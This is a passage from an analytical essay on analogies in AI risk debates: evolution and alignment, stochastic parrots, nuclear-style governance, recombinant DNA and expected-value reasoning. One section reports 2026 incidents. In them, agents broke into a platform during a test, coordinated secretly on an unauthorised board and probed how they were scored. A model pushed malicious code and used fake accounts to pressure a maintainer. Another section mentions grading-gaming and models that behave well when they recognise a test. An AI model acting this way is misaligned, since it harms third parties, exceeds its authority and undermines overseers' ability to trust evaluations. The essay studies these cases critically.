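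The 2026 post goes further than Pope and calls the argument's flaws irreparable. Its best point is that genes can't specify an abstract goal, such as spreading genes, in a way that ensures every adult will hold it regardless of upbringing. Evolution's failure at this impossible task is little evidence of how developers will do, because they can adjust the AI's "brain" directly. The post accepts only the weakest conclusion, that a selection process *can* produce goals other than the one it selects for.

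Some of its other objections are less convincing. It objects that evolution has no goals, but one commenter replied that the procedure developers use to adjust a network has none either. It also claims humans are fairly well "aligned" with spreading their genes. Another commenter replied that we have far more babies than chance would produce and far fewer than we could, so people can call this a success or a failure as they please.

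Another reply is an attempt to defend the conclusion without the analogy to evolution. On this view, good results in training don't reveal *how* a system gets them, so nobody can be sure what it will do elsewhere without studying it further. Evolution is then one piece of evidence for this claim. That seems right, but being unsure what a system will do doesn't imply that it will not share our goal, and anyone who relied on evolution to draw that inference needs a new reason.

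In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, the pessimist gives the most common defence of comparing AI training to evolution, which is that evolution is our only example of a training process producing general intelligence. That doesn't make it a good example, and the optimist points to many cases that resemble AI training in another respect, since breeders have long used selection to shape how animals behave. Breeders got loyal dogs, but when they picked the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got bullies that made their neighbours lay less. The optimist concludes that selection goes wrong when the breeder hasn't thought carefully about which behaviour is being rewarded. AI developers can also give far more detailed feedback than a count of surviving offspring.

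### Understanding values and acting on them

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued that language models had already cast doubt on some of MIRI's earlier views. MIRI's writers had stressed that human values are too complicated for anyone to write down. OpenAI's GPT-4, released that year, could judge everyday moral situations about as well as most people. Barnett reasoned that if developers could use such a model to tell good outcomes from bad, part of the problem had proved easier than MIRI expected.

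Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied that they had expected a capable AI to understand human values and not care about them, and had never predicted that it would misunderstand them. The title of Bensinger's 2013 post, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, is enough to support them on this point.

But Barnett had said he wasn't accusing them of that prediction. He claimed they had thought it hard to produce a usable standard of good and bad outcomes, which is separate from whether an AI would adopt it. The 2013 title doesn't refute this claim. MIRI's better reply is that a standard must also stay reliable when a powerful system searches for ways to satisfy it. Small-scale experiments support this. When researchers train one model to get high scores from another, quality improves at first, but with too much training the scores keep rising while quality falls. So Barnett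 seems right that models made one part of the problem easier, and MIRI can fairly say that this part was never its main worry.

### What models did in 2026

Researchers can now watch trained systems in situations their developers didn't plan for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

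The UK AI Security Institute described another case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During a test that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person outside the test. This did not make attacks less frequent, yet when researchers asked it separately, the model often described such an attack as harmful.

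That last result bears on Barnett's dispute with MIRI because the model could give the right moral judgment and still act against it, which is the gap MIRI had described. The result doesn't show that the model has alien goals, because the test ran with safeguards against hacking switched off, and a system that pursues its assigned task too single-mindedly would behave in much the same way.

Other evidence is reassuring. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that its model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though it occasionally tried to game its grading during training. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the UK institute's scenario.

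This evidence can't do much to support either the argument from evolution or its critics if both sides thought such behaviour could happen. An interest in how a test is scored looks like a motive that went along with success in training, much as the taste for sugar went along with survival. But the optimist in *The Standard Analogy* had already allowed that a system might come to value rewards themselves, or something that merely accompanied them.

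Suppose, using invented figures, that a test of this kind finds misconduct 90 percent of the time if the argument is right and 60 percent of the time if it is wrong. Misconduct then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, in favour of the argument. A clean result has a ratio of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, so it counts against the argument more strongly than misconduct counts for it. The pessimist in the dialogue dismisses good behaviour because developers have trained models to seem good. That is a fair reason to put the second ratio closer to 1, and so is the fact that the newer Claude models more often said they were being tested. But if misconduct is evidence for the argument, good behaviour must be at least some evidence against it.

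Yudkowsky and Soares can also say that their argument is about much more capable systems. This amounts to saying "not yet", and their book sets no date. Score-seeking could be an early sign of what they predict, but several rival views also predict score-seeking. Even without the comparison with evolution, the evidence from 2026 gives good reason to worry about how trained systems behave when a task and a restriction conflict.

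### The stochastic parrot

The linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced the comparison between language models and parrots in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part. A parrot can repeat a sentence without knowing what it means. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities but "without any reference to meaning".

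Much of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concerns harms that were already visible, such as prejudice in the training text and the energy that large models consume. It also warns that people will read meaning into fluent text that has none. The paper makes no dated predictions about what models will fail to do, so it would be unfair to credit Bender and her colleagues with every prediction that others have since attached to the phrase "stochastic parrot".

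An earlier paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), is easier to test. It describes an octopus that taps an undersea cable and listens to two stranded people exchange messages. The octopus learns which replies usually follow which messages and can pass for one of the pair in small talk. But when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks for help, the octopus can't give useful advice, because it has never connected the words to the things they refer to. Bender and Koller then asked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they wrote that the problem was beyond it and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model that learns from text alone.

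This prediction failed within months. GPT-3 also learned only by predicting text, and in 2020 OpenAI reported that, after a few examples, it added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers 80 percent of the time. It wasn't simply repeating sums it had read. When the researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions, they found 17. (With five-digit numbers it was right only about a tenth of the time, so it hadn't fully mastered addition either.)

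Developers now also train models on images, people's ratings and problems with checkable answers, so a defender might reasonably narrow the claim by saying that recent systems are no longer pure language models. That doesn't explain GPT-3, which was trained only on text.

Since then AI has solved problems much harder than sums. In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra checks ten predictions she made in January about what AI would be able to do by December. She had given an 80 percent chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at this year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and in July several systems got perfect scores. By August AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted.

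Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November went further. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, though Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The question had been open since 1859, so nobody had written down a proof for a model to repeat. Haphazard stitching would have had no realistic chance of producing one, even with a checker to reject mistakes.

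Models still fail at things that look much easier. Cotra judged in August that no AI could organise a typical wedding for 100 guests, and several people told her that AI agents couldn't explain their mathematics well enough to write the paper themselves. These failures show that a model's abilities are uneven. They only weakly support the parrot analogy, because a system that understood mathematics but was careless and wrote badly would fail at the same tasks.

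Bender still holds the original claim. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe language models as machines that extrude synthetic text, and say that readers supply the meaning. Someone who holds this view can consistently accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without knowing what a king is, and Lean checks proofs by applying rules to symbols, though nobody supposes that it understands them.

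This defence is coherent, but it makes the parrot analogy useless for predicting what models can do. If a system can settle the best-known problem in mathematics without reference to meaning, lacking meaning doesn't stop it from doing very hard intellectual work. The defence also conflicts with the 2020 paper, which treated simple addition as a task that needed a link between words and something outside them. Anyone who adopts the defence should therefore stop treating the analogy as evidence that AI will soon reach its limits. The warning about readers still applies, since people can read too much into fluent text that is wrong.

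### Whether the same standard applied to each

The brain comparison has held up best of the three. Its forecasts were often wrong, but they included numbers, so Crox could find the faulty number and replace it. The evolution comparison led people to ask a sensible question about trained systems, but the strong answer they drew from it now needs other support. The parrot comparison has done worst as a forecast of ability.

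These analogies can't be sorted neatly into arguments for and against concern about AI. People have used comparisons with the brain to argue both that AGI was close and that it was many decades away. Bender and her colleagues were very worried about language models, but about different harms from those that worry Yudkowsky. Readers can still ask whether each side would accept the same kind of argument if an opponent made it.

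In 2021 Yudkowsky rejected using the brain to estimate how much computing power AGI would need, because building AGI is "just too dissimilar to evolutionary biology making a human brain". Four years later he and Soares used the evolution of humans to predict what motives AI will have. These positions are consistent, because two processes can use different amounts of computation and still be similar in how loosely they control motives. But Yudkowsky had asked Cotra for more than a general resemblance, and Pope asked the same of him.

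Critics of the evolution argument sometimes scrutinize the analogies they prefer less closely. One commenter on the 2026 post suggested comparing AI training with the way a person's inborn rewards shape the values they learn, and welcomed the different conclusions this led to. The mechanism in this comparison is closer to AI training than evolution is, since brains and language models both adjust a network directly as they learn. But evolution shaped those inborn rewards over a very long time, while the ones developers give to AI are recent and often crude. Supporters of this comparison need to show that the difference doesn't matter, just as supporters of the evolution analogy had to answer Pope.

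Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that people who expect AI to destroy the world offer no standard argument that anyone could refute. One reader answered that there are good reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour not to appear in advance. That may be true, but someone defending a false theory would say the same, so it can't raise anyone's confidence. Barnett and colleagues aim their complaint only at those who expect disaster, but it applies equally to the claim that models have no real understanding, once its defenders have made that claim compatible with any result.

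Critics have been toughest on Cotra, although her claims are the easiest to check. She published her inputs and named the one she had studied least. She has since scored her own forecasts in public, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she called some of her January forecasts "much too conservative" within weeks of making them. People can therefore measure how wrong she was, which they can't do for the four-step argument from evolution or the 2021 parrot analogy, because neither included a number or a date.

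## Weighing analogies in debates about dangerous new technologies

Moravec and Cotra compared computers with brains to forecast what would happen. In public debate, people also use analogies to recommend what to do, and one comparison often serves both purposes. Someone who says that AI is like nuclear weapons may mean that it could kill millions of people, or that governments should send inspectors to AI laboratories. These conclusions need separate tests. Whether AI could kill millions depends on what AI systems can do and who or what controls them, and whether inspections would work depends on what inspectors could find.

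Nuclear weapons are a poor guide to how AI might cause harm. A nuclear bomb destroys a city through a chain reaction, which physicists could describe before anyone had built a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023) points out that it is much less clear how AI could cause a catastrophe. Even Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would pursue its own objectives, unlike a nuclear weapon, which is a tool that people control. Hiroshima proved that a new technology can be catastrophic, but it hardly changes the probability that AI is dangerous, because we would know about Hiroshima whether or not AI was dangerous.

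Most researchers who compare AI to nuclear technology do so for purposes that don't require the two to be closely alike. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many used the analogy to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn from failures, or to get ambitious proposals considered.

One of her examples comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, despite its extreme security. Ord concluded that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals would be close behind and leave them little time. The argument requires the two cases to be alike in only one way, that rivals can steal ideas. One difference between the cases strengthens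 it, because AI companies have been easier to steal from. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) reports that in 2024 no AI company had reached even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and inspects civil nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. In February 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the world may need something like the IAEA for AI, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports.

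The first step in Bartha's test is to ask why something works in the source case. Nuclear inspections work largely because every bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Few countries can make these materials, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) argues that AI has no such ingredient, because it is essentially software that people can copy and put to almost any use.

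Belfield replies that this describes the finished system, not how companies make it. Training the most advanced models takes a vast number of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Each type of equipment on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, but many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Belfield proposes an agency that would set safety standards for large training runs, check that countries enforced them, and help spread the benefits of AI. Countries would have a reason to join, because those that refused could not import advanced chips.

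The agency could do some checks remotely. In one proposal, auditors would send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that returned its solution late might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditors would learn only whether the chip was in use, so the company could keep its work secret.

Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, notes that British and American government institutes already test AI models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies. He asks why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance, since nuclear inspections reassure countries that could never build an inspectorate themselves.

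On the other side, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that chips are a poor analogue for uranium. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips into China, and other manufacturers may eventually catch up. Better methods also let developers do more with fewer chips. Hatz reports that even supporters of chip controls acknowledge that chips are harder to find because they give off no radiation, and that releasing a trained model for anyone to copy has no nuclear counterpart.

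The improvement in methods seems the most serious of these problems. Belfield describes rules that apply to training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, as Scott Alexander found it had been, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take fewer than 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, far below the threshold. Inspectors could watch the first company to reach a dangerous ability but would probably miss later ones. Belfield accepts that large improvements in methods would make his proposals much less attractive.

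Violations also have to be punished once they are detected, and the IAEA has no power to do that. The main example in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) is Iran, whose secret nuclear programme came to light through Iranian whistleblowers. IAEA inspectors then investigated and reported Iran to the UN Security Council. Sanctions led to a deal that took effect in 2016, but the United States withdrew in 2018. Wasil concludes that such an agency can supply trustworthy information, but that powerful countries decide what happens next. In 2025, American and Israeli forces attacked Iranian nuclear sites.

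They would also have to create the agency first. The London policy institute Chatham House (2026) thinks the politics and economics of AI make global coordination close to impossible for now, and advises governments to prepare for what they could agree on after a crisis. Nuclear history offers some support for this view. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under international control, and the Soviet Union refused because it thought the plan would preserve American dominance. Anyone who cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, as a precedent should also take this earlier failure into account.

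So the nuclear analogy moderately supports inspecting large data centres while the most dangerous AI abilities still require them. It gives little reason to expect inspectors to stop those abilities from spreading once they can be developed without such centres. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that an AI agency could copy the IAEA's structure but lack the ways of measuring that made the IAEA useful.

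### Barnett's case against AI analogies

Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that people should largely stop relying on analogies in debates about AI risk. He listed ten that writers and researchers had used, including comparisons of AI to an alien species, an engineered virus and a demon that programmers summon without knowing what will come. In his view, people learn almost nothing from such comparisons about how real AI systems work, but are left feeling that somebody has a credible model of those systems.

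Barnett also thought people picked their analogies selectively. Ajeya Cotra had relayed a comparison between training AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but still attack you as an adult. Barnett asked why she had not chosen a golden retriever. He accepted that a well-raised animal *could* turn on its owner, as the chimpanzee shows, but he saw no reason to think the chimpanzee a likelier model for AI than the dog. He complained that people who made such comparisons were quick to find fault with comforting ones, such as the one between AI and a tool like Google Maps.

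Barnett objected to some uses of analogies but accepted them for explaining an idea. He also accepted them for estimating how often something happens, if a person first looks for all the relevant cases, including those that don't support their view.

Several people replied that nobody can think without analogies. Even "AI runs on computer chips" makes listeners recall other things that run on chips, and some of those memories will mislead them. One critic noticed that Barnett himself had described future AIs as "born directly into our society", which invites readers to think of children. Barnett answered that he had labelled the passage as a picture rather than an argument. It may well be true that all thought relies on analogies, but that doesn't help anyone defend the chimpanzee analogy. Bad thinking would rely on analogies too, so we would still have to tell it apart from good thinking.

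Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave a better reply, which was that critics should judge an analogy by whether it makes its particular point, not by whether the two things are alike overall. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and the comparison doesn't fail because nobody can tie a parcel with a field. Another writer made a similar distinction. Covid showed why it helps to act early against anything that grows exponentially, and that lesson might apply to AI. But "regulate AI like a pathogen" assumes that AI shares many features of pathogens that it may not have.

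This agrees with what Norton and Bartha say about analogies in science. But it does not fully answer Barnett, because people often use a comparison to make a narrow point and rely on its frightening or comforting associations to persuade others of more. Byrnes admitted that people on every side do this.

A third suggestion was to offer analogies in opposing pairs and explain where AI falls between them. One useful pair is the chimpanzee and the retriever. People can raise both with care from birth, so upbringing doesn't explain why the adult dog is safer. The main difference is that breeders spent many generations selecting dogs that got on with people. Researchers can then investigate, without relying on either analogy, whether AI training changes a system's underlying dispositions, as breeding does, or only its outward behavior.

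### False alarms and ordinary technologies

People who doubt that AI is a special danger also use analogies, such as comparing fears about AI to past alarms that proved false. In 1968, for example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The doubters argue that if most such fears were groundless, the fear of AI probably is too.

Barnett's rule about looking for all the relevant cases applies here as well. A list of false alarms is not a track record until someone adds the alarms that were right, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol. Even the list of false ones may be wrong. In 2013 Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment for the European Environment Agency. They found only four in which regulators had clearly acted against a danger that wasn't real. Many of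 the others were real dangers, or scientists had not settled the question. (They did not count groundless fears that regulators ignored, so the review can't show how often alarms in general are right.)

Nobody could look back on a prediction of human extinction that came true, so survivors would see only false alarms whether the risk had been large or small. Records of lesser disasters don't have this problem, so they are a better guide.

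A more careful argument compares AI with particular technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) count even electricity and the internet as normal, so a technology can be normal in their sense and still matter a great deal. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species and expect that people can manage it much as they have managed other powerful inventions.

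A known mechanism supports the comparison between AI and electricity. American factories began to use electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The economist Paul David explained that owners first had to redesign their factories, which had been laid out around a central steam engine. If companies must reorganise in a similar way to use AI, its economic effects will also take time.

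This supports a conclusion about speed, but much less about safety. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that a change can arrive gradually and still be unlike any before it. Slow adoption by ordinary firms also wouldn't prevent an accident inside the company that built the system. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim about speed too, along with the claim that people can control advanced AI without first making its aims match theirs.

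In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say they have made predictions that can show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, though they attach no probabilities to them. They need such predictions because their category of "normal technology" includes both electricity and the internet, and could be stretched to include almost anything. They acknowledge in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that opposing worldviews can each seem true by definition to the people who hold them.

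### "AI is different"

When someone cites a reassuring precedent, people worried about AI often answer that AI is different. *But AI is Different*, a 2026 post, objects that no evidence can count against this answer, and gives three examples. If someone points out that rulers have controlled unwilling populations for thousands of years, the answer is that superintelligence will be more capable and more alien than any population. If someone points out that humans don't single-mindedly pursue one goal, the answer is that a more intelligent system might. If someone points out that shortages of computing power hold back progress, the answer is that a smarter system will find a way round them. The post argues that this irrefutable premise explains why informed people disagree so widely, with some putting the risk at 1 percent and others at 50.

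Historians still argue about what ended slavery, although they have full archives. Predicting the effects of a machine that doesn't exist should be even harder.

One reader answered that a new technology sometimes differs from earlier ones in an obvious way. Electricity and television did not automate all mental work, but nobody had a clear account of how they could have. The mechanism by which AI might do so is much clearer, so the earlier cases are weak evidence about whether it will.

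This is the best reply because it specifies which difference undermines the analogy, so people can examine the claim. For example, rulers could control unwilling populations partly because a person can be in only one place at a time. A program that can copy itself to other computers lacks that limitation, and researchers can test whether a given system can do this. But the post's objection to "a smarter system will find a way round it" is fair, because someone could say that about any obstacle without identifying a particular difference.

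Another commenter, Luci, who claims to be an autonomous AI agent, argued that if we know too little to call AI different, we also know too little to call it the same, since choosing a reference class for something unprecedented is as uncertain as rejecting one. That seems right. Luci added that wide uncertainty about very large harms is a reason for caution. But caution can mean anything from extra testing to a worldwide ban, and we can't tell from uncertainty alone which measures would do more good than harm.

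### Recombinant DNA

Biologists had a similar argument in the early 1970s, and we know how it turned out. They had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and ten other scientists asked researchers worldwide to hold off on the experiments that worried the group most.

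About 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules along these lines in 1976.

Both sides in the debate over recombinant DNA used analogies. The biologist Erwin Chargaff compared the work with nuclear physics and thought it worse in one way, because people can stop splitting atoms but can't recall a new form of life. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for such experiments, brought up Frankenstein. The scientists who wrote the rules relied on a comparison with laboratories that study dangerous germs, whose staff sometimes become infected. The microbiologist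 Bernard Davis countered that the same kind of experiment had already happened in nature, since gut bacteria have always lived among dead human cells and their DNA. He also argued that a bacterium carrying useless foreign genes would probably lose out to its rivals.

The comparison with germs was the most useful because biologists could list the conditions under which it would hold. To cause an epidemic, the altered bacteria would have to survive in people, spread between them and make them ill. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that altering K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, in this way could not turn it into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists then put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into K-12 bacteria and fed them to mice, and the mice did not become infected. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed only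 ordinary precautions or were exempt.

The feared epidemics never came, and Berg wrote in 2008 that no documented hazard to public health had resulted from the technology. Some related fears were better founded. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding a single gene to the mousepox virus had unexpectedly made it deadly even to some vaccinated mice. The Soviet Union also used genetic engineering in its biological weapons programme, a danger that the organisers of Asilomar had left off the agenda.

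The harmless outcome doesn't by itself show that the caution of 1975 was a mistake. Suppose the cautious side had put the chance of a disaster at 2 percent and their critics had put it at zero. The absence of a disaster would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.98, which is almost no evidence against the cautious side. The precautions may also have prevented an accident in the early years. Decades of safe work under looser rules and the tests on K-12 are much better evidence that the danger was small, but nobody had either in 1975.

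A critic could more reasonably object that the safety rules delayed research. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to work in a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, a military research site in England, and ended up with the rat gene by mistake. Scientists working with Genentech produced insulin first, using a human gene they had assembled from chemicals, a method the rules did not cover. Whether such delays were worthwhile depends on how large the risk seemed at the time and how much the precautions reduced it.

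### Bringing in the stakes

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a technology has a 2 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000 units, and a precaution that costs 5 would halve that chance. The expected benefit of the precaution is

$$(0.02 - 0.01) \times 1000 = 10$$

The precaution can be expected to save twice what it costs, so it is worth taking even though the technology is 98 percent likely to be harmless without it.

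If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk exceeds 1 percent, an analogy can change the decision without making the danger likely. Someone who estimates the risk at 0.5 percent and then hears an analogy with a likelihood ratio of 3 should raise their estimate to about 1.5 percent and take the precaution. But if an advocate could have found a fitting analogy almost as easily for a harmless technology, the ratio might be only 1.06. The estimate should then stay close to 0.5 percent, and the precaution would not be worth taking.

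One objection is that this reasoning could justify almost any precaution. If the possible loss is a billion units, a precaution that uses up 5 units breaks even by lowering the probability of that loss by one in 200 million. Anyone can imagine a disaster that large and find something frightening to compare it with.

One limit is to ignore a comparison until somebody explains how the harm would happen. The fear about *E. coli* and the comparison between long nanotubes and asbestos pass this test, but the Frankenstein comparison doesn't. A clever person can invent a mechanism for most far-fetched fears, but critics can then attack that mechanism. Naming a bigger loss also shouldn't strengthen a case by itself. If an advocate raises the loss from a thousand units to a billion without new evidence, listeners may reasonably think the bigger disaster far less probable.

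The calculation should also include the drawbacks of caution, including its risks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they call it brittle to rely on a single chokepoint to stop the spread of AI, and prefer to build up defences across society. If the precaution in the example brought its own 0.5 percent chance of losing 1,000 units, perhaps because a government misused its emergency powers, its expected cost would rise from 5 to 10 units and it would only break even. Frightening comparisons can also support opposite conclusions. A person who fears that AI will resemble nuclear weapons should also consider the fear that a world agency to control it will resemble a tyranny, and ask for a mechanism in each case.

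Society can't pay for every precaution that passes, either. Two hundred measures at 5 units each would cost 1,000 units, as much as the disaster itself, so society has to choose among them. Measures that would help under several views of the danger, such as making important software harder to attack, have an advantage.

The remaining limit is that cheap tests should come before expensive measures. Suppose the 2 percent chance of disaster comes from a 4 percent chance that the dangerous mechanism exists and a 50 percent chance of disaster if it does. A reliable test for the mechanism costs 1 unit. The table gives the expected cost of each choice, including losses from any disaster that still happens.

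| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 |
| Take the precaution now | 15 |
| Test first, and take the precaution only if the mechanism exists | 11.2 |
| The same, but the delay makes the precaution half as effective | 16.2 |

Testing first is best when there is time, because the test will probably show that the precaution isn't needed. If waiting would make the precaution only half as effective, acting at once is better.

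For AI, tests may be expensive, and they may be unreliable because a system can recognise a test and behave well for that reason. The probabilities are also very uncertain, since the public's answers differed a millionfold depending on whether people gave them as odds or percentages. When estimates are that unstable, a calculation like this can still show which assumptions a proposal depends on, but it can't settle whether to adopt a costly and permanent measure.

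A temporary measure is easier to justify because people can drop it if the danger turns out to be small. The biologists at Asilomar accepted precautions while the danger was unknown, and the NIH relaxed the rules as test results came in.
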